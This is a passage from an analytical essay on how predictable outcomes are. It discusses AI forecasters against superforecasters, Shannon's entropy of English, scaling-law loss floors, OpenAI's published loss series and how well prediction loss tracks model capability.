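In later work, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth and divided prediction error into two parts, similar to entropy and avoidable error. The first is the variation in outcomes among families with identical recorded data, which no model using those data can remove. It can come from events after the last survey, topics the survey didn't cover, and inaccurate answers. The second is learning error, the difference between a model's predictions and the best predictions possible from those data. A better survey could reduce the first part, and data on more families could reduce the second. The forty interviews can show that these sources of error exist, but can't measure how much each contributes.

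Policies can help people even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. A city could learn from a randomised trial that rent subsidies cut evictions by a third, without being able to tell which families would otherwise have lost their homes. Better predictions would help the city target the subsidies.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with superforecasters on the main public tests. One of these, ForecastBench, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't have been in the systems' training data. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, 0.101. (ForecastBench uses a version of the score that is half as large, so always saying 50% scores 0.25.) The institute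 projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

Parity came slightly sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and combines several models' forecasts. By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8.

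Harford considers all these forecasters closer to the chimpanzee (50) than to an infallible oracle (100). But it may be impossible for any real forecaster to get near 100. Harford's examples imply that the index subtracts the square root of the average squared error from one and multiplies the result by 100. On that scale, the best possible forecaster of the 70% coin scores 54. To judge whether 69 is poor or excellent, we would need to know the highest score a real forecaster could get on these questions.

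The comparison with humans also has a weakness. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two sides have answered different questions, and the institute compares them using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline stays fixed while the competitor keeps improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

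Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises the separate problem that a system could score well on the benchmark's prediction-platform questions by copying the current market price, which forecasters are shown. These questions make up about half of the benchmark by design. As of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten the market price, and 442 had done worse. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

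Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the humans' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, minus the same quantity for the professionals. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the right answer about 18% less probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for each season:

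| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest difference is tiny, but Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be somewhat better than the other. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

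In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Alexander concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Direct comparisons firmly support the claim that AI equals top humans, but don't yet show that it beats them.

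### Have humans already reached the limit?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They add that this applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They argue that the error in forecasting such events cannot be reduced below a high level, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

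When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, bots were far behind trained humans. AI has since had a chance to overtake them but has only drawn level, so the prediction has held so far. But AI would also draw level on its way to overtaking humans, and a few months near parity aren't enough to show whether it will. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, since it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

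Their explanation, that humans are near the limit, is harder to test. One clue is whether equally good forecasters agree. Suppose one gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 80%. If it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while a forecast of 70% would have an error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.50 and the 70% forecast has an error of 0.49. In general, for forecasts a and b and an outcome y,

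((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − ¼(a − b)².

If two forecasters are equally accurate overall but often disagree, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either forecaster alone, so neither is predicting as well as their combined knowledge allows.

The bots and professionals did disagree. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The spread of the results implies that the scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, yet averaging the two teams' forecasts would have gained at most about half a point. This is weak support for Narayanan and Kapoor, because two very different kinds of forecaster ended up close together. As with the Fragile Families teams, though, the agreement could come from shared information, since both read much the same news. Averaging can't remove a mistake that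 both make.

De Neufville gives reasons to expect further improvement. Some AI agents still can't read certain web pages, which should be easy to fix. AI agents can also use information that human forecasters rarely have time to find. For one Metaculus question, an agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. Like the sensor in the coin example, this extra information lowers the floor on forecasting error. A human team's error could be close to the floor for people who read English-language news and still be well above the floor for a system that reads everything.

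### Forecasts that change the outcome

People, unlike storms, can react to a forecast about themselves. The traffic service discussed earlier could allow for this, because exactly one announcement, 40%, would remain true after drivers heard it. In other cases several announcements would remain true. Suppose a trusted agency publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it says 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it says 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Either forecast would be accurate, and the agency couldn't find out which was correct by learning more about the bank, because the chance of failure depends on which forecast it publishes.

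Accuracy scores can then reward harmful forecasts. The average log loss is 0.29 bits for the calm forecast and 0.08 for the alarming one, so an agency judged only on log loss would do best by causing the bank to fail. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's related worry that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

Other forecasts fail because people act on them. If epidemiologists predict 100,000 deaths and people stay at home as a result, perhaps only 10,000 die. The forecast looks badly wrong in a table of results, although it may have accurately predicted what would have happened if nobody had changed their behaviour, which is what a government needs to know. When people act on forecasts, the record can therefore understate how useful the forecaster was.

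When traders in financial markets discover that a share will be worth more next month, they buy it and the price rises today. Later price movements are mostly ones that nobody foresaw, so prices can be hard to predict even when traders are very good at forecasting. A trader with better forecasts than everyone else can still profit, but the profit shrinks as others catch up.

### Opponents who randomise

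An opponent may also try to be unpredictable. The simplest model of this is matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability q. If the first player knows q, their best plan is always to guess the more likely side, which wins with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. At q = 0.6, the first player wins 60% of the time. The second player can reduce this to 50% by setting q to one half, for instance by tossing a coin. The first player then loses 1 bit per round, however intelligent they are and even if they have a complete psychological profile of the opponent.

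People who make their choices without tossing a coin are easier to predict. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that looked for patterns in a person's choices in this game. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%, far more than chance would explain. A smarter predictor would presumably have won more, until its opponents noticed and began choosing by coin toss.

Randomising protects a player less when the options are unequal. Suppose a convoy can deliver 100 tonnes of supplies by road or 50 by a mountain track, and an enemy can block only one route. A blocked convoy delivers nothing. The convoy's best strategy is to choose at random, taking the road a third of the time. It then delivers 33 tonnes on average whichever route the enemy blocks, because a third of 100 equals two thirds of 50. To keep the enemy from predicting its route, the convoy must usually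 take the worse one.

The enemy cannot push the average below 33 tonnes by guessing better. But if it blows up a bridge on the track and then blocks the road, the convoy delivers nothing. The limit on prediction hasn't changed, but the enemy has become much more effective by finding an option that wasn't in the original game. It had to predict that the track would be useless without the bridge, but that is easier than predicting a coin toss.

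### Questions that tournaments leave out

Most tournament questions have answers within a year. Kokotajlo reports that IARPA's questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and Metaculus's spring 2026 questions resolved between January and May. There is much less evidence about longer periods. In Tetlock's first study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and he sees no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use this kind of unpredictability to argue that AI would gain little advantage in long-term strategy. But simple rules beat those same experts, so the five-year figure is a poor guide to what a better forecaster could do.

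Tournament organisers also choose their questions, so the scores don't measure how predictable the world is in general. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that IARPA picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This makes sense in a competition, since a question everyone can answer, such as whether France will still exist next month, doesn't show who forecasts well. The questions must also have answers that a judge can check. This excludes "Will this treaty make the region safer?", though a diplomat may care more about that than about the date of the signing.

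Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions may not do as well on unprecedented changes. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. One such surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but a long series of errors in the same direction suggests that the forecasters could have done better.

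The largest omission is the effects of actions, because tournament questions are mostly only about what will happen. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win the next election, from causal forecasts, such as whether their victory would make a recession more likely. As with the hospital records discussed earlier, the two can differ, because a weak economy may be the reason the Democrats win.

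About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expect it to improve gradually. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure directly how much difference it made. Nobody can replay an election, so researchers have to check real-world causal forecasts against randomised trials where these exist, and otherwise against much weaker evidence.

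## Language models: how close is text prediction to its limit?

A forecasting tournament settles perhaps a few hundred questions in a season. Text supplies far more, because each word in a document that a language model hasn't seen is a question with a known answer. Developers can score millions of these predictions in an afternoon and measure a model's loss to two or three decimal places. The lowest loss any model could reach is much harder to measure, because nobody knows the true probability of each next word.

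### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951 Claude Shannon tried to measure the entropy of English by having a person predict text. He reduced text to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all of them were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. The person read the start of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next symbol until they got it right, then moved on to the one after. Shannon recorded how many guesses each symbol took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times, and only 8 symbols took more than five guesses.

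The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagined giving the list to the guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could rebuild the passage by taking their first guess wherever the count was 1, their second wherever it was 2, and so on.

Let qᵢ be the share of letters that took i guesses. For a guesser who always tries letters in order of their true probability, Shannon proved that the entropy H lies between two bounds:

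Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ Σ qᵢ log₂ 1/qᵢ.

Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the remaining 20%. The formula then puts the entropy between 0.40 and 0.72 bits per letter. The range can't be narrower because the counts don't show how sure the guesser was of each letter. If every letter were an 80–20 choice, the entropy would be 0.72 bits. If 60% of the letters were certain and the rest were 50–50 choices, the first guess would still be right 80% of the time, but the entropy would be only 0.40 bits.

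When the guesser could see the 100 preceding letters, Shannon's bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Sampling error aside, the upper bound holds for any guesser, but the lower bound assumes an ideal one. A person who tries letters in the wrong order needs more guesses, which can push the calculated lower bound above the true entropy. Shannon thought the lower bound was loose enough to allow for this, but he didn't prove it.

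Later researchers mostly refined Shannon's upper figure. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, using the size of the bets to measure their confidence, and got about 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon's figures came from a single guesser, whereas in 2019 Geng Ren, Shuntaro Takahashi and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii repeated Shannon's experiment online with 172,954 guesses and estimated 1.22 bits.

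Language models have since done much better than these people. In Greene's compression test, described earlier, Qwen3-14B needed only 0.6 bits per byte of news text, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. The comparison is rough because the news articles had capitals and punctuation, which Shannon left out, and the model had much more than 100 letters of context. Still, the model's loss was about half the human figure, so a good deal of what human guessers failed to predict seems to have been predictable. The model's loss also matches Shannon's lower bound, but that bound was not strict, so a lower loss may still be possible.

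### The constant in scaling laws

Another way to look for the floor is to train many models of different sizes and work out where their losses are heading. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each model learned from between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides text. They then fitted a curve to the results:

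L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where L is the average log loss per token, using natural logarithms, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third is the cost of having finite data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves 1.69. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore interpreted the constant as the entropy of natural text, just as Henighan and colleagues had for images and video.

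Their largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, which comes to about 1.94 before the terms are rounded. If we take the constant literally, 87% of Chinchilla's loss in 2022 was irreducible, and later models could predict the same text better only by reducing the other 13%.

The constant is much too uncertain to justify giving it to three digits. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, recovered most of the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the same formula again. They found that the published curve matched the points poorly, and their own fit had a constant of 1.82. On the new curve, Chinchilla's avoidable loss is about 0.16 instead of 0.25, a drop of more than a third from refitting essentially the same data.

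A small example shows why the constant is so sensitive. Suppose we train three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing, and their losses are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The first drop is 0.10 and the second is 0.08, or 80% of the first. If every further tenfold increase brings 80% of the previous drop, the remaining drops are 0.064, 0.051 and so on, which add up to 0.32. The floor is then 0.82 − 0.32, or 0.50. Here is the same calculation with a slightly different third measurement:

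| Loss with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing | Fitted constant |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.81 | 0 |

Changing one measurement by 0.01 moves the estimated floor from 0.50 to zero. Fits to hundreds of models are far more stable, but they also extrapolate well beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

The calculation also assumes that the drops will keep shrinking in the same proportion, which researchers can check only over the range of sizes they have tried. Another kind of network might also do better than the calculation suggests, just as it might do better than Henighan and colleagues' constant.

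Even a perfectly fitted constant would apply only to the text, tokenization and context length used to measure the loss. More context from the same document can reduce the lowest possible loss, as the sensor did for the coin.

### OpenAI's loss series

Since about 2023 the leading AI companies have kept most of their loss figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. In the same post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the methods behind modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that companies should share their losses as a basis for common safety standards.

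OpenAI calls its measure log-perplexity, which is the average log loss per token, using natural logarithms (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values from Pachocki's post. The last column of the table below converts each value into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

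| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | 45% or more |
| One of the recent models | about 0.76 | 47% |

All of these values are far below Hoffmann and colleagues' constant of 1.69, including the one for GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. They don't contradict it, because OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. Code has a strict grammar and is repetitive, so it is easier to predict than ordinary web text.

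Two days after OpenAI published the series, METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The series covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of code that it had held out of their training. Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving one internal OpenAI model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

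The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times. Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating two slopes and a breakpoint, and only a few of them date from after the break.

The earlier slope also poorly describes what happened before 2026. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and the breakpoint, but it had already fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which took about four months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So the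 loss dropped early, stayed roughly flat for a long time apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply starting with GPT-5.3.

### Why did the loss start falling faster?

Scaling laws by themselves predict that if a company increases its computing at a steady rate and changes nothing else, its models' loss will fall more and more slowly. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times as many parameters cut the term for model size by a little more than half. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left of that term by the same proportion, so it reduces the loss by less.

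One possible explanation is that research sped up, perhaps because AI systems now help with it. According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Pachocki's post, AI has begun to contribute ideas for training algorithms. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in this kind of training is conceivable as soon as 2027, but that forecast doesn't tell us how much AI contributed to the fall in 2026.

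The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train successfully on a larger scale. Once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research took effect in a single model, and OpenAI could quickly use the extra computing power it had built up in the meantime. The model, codenamed Spud, appeared around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw also cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, which would fit into the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to know that it is correct.

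This explanation fits both the flat stretch and the fall, since the same delay would have produced both. Anthropic's loss curve, published by Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives it some support. According to Techkoll, that curve had kept falling before 2026, and its fall sped up less clearly.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from better research and how much from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the amount of computing used in training. If the recent models lay on the same curve as the older ones, larger runs would explain the fall. If they lay below it, OpenAI would also have found ways to get more out of each unit of computing.

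The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out data. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports one of Ord's criticisms, which is that the test text is code and recent models train more heavily on code. Their loss could therefore have fallen faster on this test than on other kinds of text.

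Ivanov checked this on the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, by measuring each one's loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one kind of text well also tended to predict the others well, and Ivanov concludes that the choice of code doesn't matter much. This makes Ord's worry less likely to explain the whole fall, but a smaller effect is still possible, because two losses can rank models in nearly the same order even if one falls twice as fast as the other. OpenAI's models may also differ from the ones Ivanov tested.

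A change in how models divide text into tokens could also distort the series. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 90. If one method divides the file into 100 tokens, the average loss is 0.90 per token. If a new method divides it into 90 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, even though the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, so an uncorrected switch would have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4. This could explain part of the flat stretch, but not a fall that began two years later.

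Newer models may also have an advantage because their training data end later and cover more recent programming tools. If the test code uses those tools, newer models will predict it more easily. The improvement would be real, but some of it would come from newer information rather than a better way of learning.

Delayed work and larger training runs seem the most likely main causes, because they explain the timing without any new assumption about the speed of research. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for forecasts of how fast AI will advance, but less for whether text prediction had reached its limit by 2025. Unless the whole fall is an artefact, each explanation implies that GPT-5.2's base model still had avoidable error.

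### Better data or better models?

Knowing where past improvements came from helps us judge how long the loss can keep falling. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested this with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the texts from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that its makers filtered with a trained classifier.

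They then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years. If a 2019 recipe does much better with 2025 text, the improvement must come from the text. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and asked how much less computing a newer combination needed to reach the same score. Comparing their loss on a fixed text would have been unfair, because a model predicts text better when it resembles its training text.

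With a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were largely independent. Adding a fixed gain for the model to a fixed gain for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two efficiency factors can be multiplied, the total is about 44, so the computing needed for a given score roughly halved each year.

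Chinchilla's training used nearly 60,000 times as much computing as the largest models in this experiment, and the balance may be different at that scale. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large model can learn from text of mixed quality, and strict filtering might hurt it by leaving so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. They also think their measure undervalues work on models, because much of that work made very large training runs possible, and an experiment with small models doesn't count that benefit.

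The result makes it harder to say that text has a single floor. A scaling law describes how a model's loss changes as it reads more of the same kind of text. A model trained only on pages recommended on Reddit might level off on OpenAI's code at a much higher loss than a model trained on code would reach. Loss can therefore level off because a company has exhausted its data, even when other data would still lower the loss.

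A shortage of training text could also limit progress. AI companies have increased the amount of text they use much faster than people write new text, and careful selection can improve a fixed collection only so far. Companies now add text written by AI models, but Patel and Han didn't test how well this works. They see no particular reason to expect it to fail, but if it did, the main source of progress in their experiment would run out. The shortage would then make the loss level off, possibly well above the entropy of the text being predicted.

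### Can a falling curve show where it will stop?

The latest models in OpenAI's series show no plateau. Raschka takes this as confirmation that this kind of training never stopped improving and only received less attention than reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But the stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 looked very much like a plateau. Anyone who had fitted a constant to those models in late 2025, leaving out GPT-4.5 as an oddity, would probably have put the floor at around 0.9, yet within a year OpenAI had models below 0.8.

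The steep line since February 2026 can't continue for long either. Falling by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in about five years. A loss of zero would mean that a model could predict every comment, variable name and typing error in the code with certainty. The fall therefore has to slow before then, but the slope doesn't show at what loss.

A model's measured loss, like a forecaster's error, is only an upper bound on the lowest loss possible. A loss of 0.76 on code shows that the code's entropy, given what the model could see, is at most 0.76. A better model lowers this bound, but testing more models can't establish a lower bound, because the measurement doesn't separate entropy from avoidable error. A flattened loss curve doesn't establish one either, since the avoidable error may have stopped shrinking for reasons unrelated to the text.

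To set a lower bound on a model's loss, we need to know something about how the text was produced. Suppose a program inserted a randomly generated 128-bit identifier into a file of 1,000 tokens. No predictor can do better than chance on the identifier the first time it appears, so it adds 128 bits to the loss, or about 89 nats, the natural-logarithm units OpenAI uses. The average loss on files like this therefore can't fall below about 0.089 nats per token. We can calculate this without training a model only because we know how the program chose the identifier. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a programmer chooses a variable name or decides what to write next. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that the entropy floor of such text is unknown.

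## Language models: does better prediction bring more capability?

Developers care about a model's loss mainly because they expect a model that predicts text better to do other things better too. The ceiling argument depends on whether a model can become more capable while its loss stays the same. If it can't, the lowest achievable loss also limits what language models can do.

### Why predicting text might require intelligence

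Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective novel to illustrate why better prediction could bring more capability. Near the end, the detective announces who committed the murder, and the next word is a name. To give the right name a high probability, a model must infer it from the plot and the clues. Text has many other places like this, such as the last line of a calculation or the diagnosis after a list of symptoms.

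An important new ability can lower a model's average loss only slightly, while learning something trivial can lower it much more. Suppose a murder mystery of 100,000 tokens has six equally likely suspects. Guessing among them gives a loss of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, on the murderer's name. Solving the case reduces that to zero, which lowers the average loss over the novel by about 0.00002 nats per token. If a model hadn't learned that the publisher uses single quotation marks, and gave them a 50% chance at each of the 2,000 places where a quotation opens, the total loss from this would be about 770 times the loss from not knowing the murderer.

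Pachocki thinks that in practice the loss has tracked capability well. According to overfeed.news, the post says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that we should expect further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. These are small steps, given that GPT-3.5's loss was 0.99.

Earlier studies of base models support the idea that better prediction brings more capability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how well about thirty public models compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the models' average scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Lower loss means better compression, and in each area the correlation between loss and score was about −0.95. Loss therefore accounted for roughly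 90% of the variation in scores, even though the models came from many organisations.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues looked for thresholds in the same year. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got similar scores whatever their size. On some harder tests, including school mathematics problems, every model did no better than chance until its loss fell below a certain value. Its scores then began to improve. This is the pattern Pachocki describes, on a much smaller scale.

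But both studies found the pattern after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss in OpenAI's series. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a prediction of this kind, but "transformative" is vague enough that it may be hard to tell whether the prediction came true. The OpenAI models that predicted best also had the newest post-training, so their mathematics results may not have come from the lower loss alone.

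### Models with equal losses and unequal abilities

To separate the two, we need models that differ in post-training but not in loss. OpenAI's o1 and o3 allow this comparison, although they weren't built for it. They came out of developers' shift from training ever larger base models to giving existing ones large amounts of reinforcement learning, which *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes. Both models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and were far better than earlier models at hard mathematics and programming.

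In December 2026 Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, put OpenAI's losses next to these models' scores on a capability index. The index is Anthropic's own version of one that Epoch AI publishes. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each follows the curve

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting procedure finds the values that best match all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150.

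oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post, lists the values for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss of its base model | Capability index (Anthropic's version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Measurement error can't explain that rise. On the public index, for example, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, plus or minus about five points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses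 but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking models by loss can put them in the wrong order. Its lower loss may still have helped, since it scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If the lower loss produced that whole gain, which is a generous assumption because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, then o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o was equivalent to a fall in loss of about 0.06. The loss of OpenAI's later base models has fallen by more than that, so better prediction could also produce a gain as large as o3's.

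The equal losses are less of a coincidence than they look, because OpenAI's figures describe the base model, and two products built on the same base model have the same loss. The table doesn't show how well o3 itself would predict text, and post-training often makes a model worse at prediction. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, the base model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training the difference was about seven points, although people preferred to use the post-trained model.

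Letting a model reason in writing doesn't reduce its perplexity either, according to a remark by Pachocki reported by overfeed.news. But it helps the model a great deal in answering questions, much as a pencil helps someone multiply two long numbers.

The timing of progress across the industry is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index began rising faster in 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and reinforcement learning increased. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat at the time, and thezvi concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

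### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

A few pairs of models can show that a gap exists but not how large it usually is. Ivanov estimated this from the 19 downloadable reasoning models described in the previous section, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation of the form

index = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date),

with the loss adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens. The coefficient c is how much the index rises per year among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best downloadable reasoning model at any given time improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

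The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Huang and colleagues got about the same figure from the loss alone, but they tested base models, which have no post-training to adjust for.

The split between the 52% and the rest does not cleanly separate post-training from better prediction, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months apart from the measured loss. That includes post-training, longer reasoning at the time of use, and changes to the training text that help with benchmarks without making ordinary web pages easier to predict. The models also all had some form of reasoning training, so the sample misses the jump from GPT-4o to o1 and includes only what followed it. The sample is also small, at 19 models. Ivanov found that restricting it to a single developer could change the result noticeably, though still within the margin of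 error.

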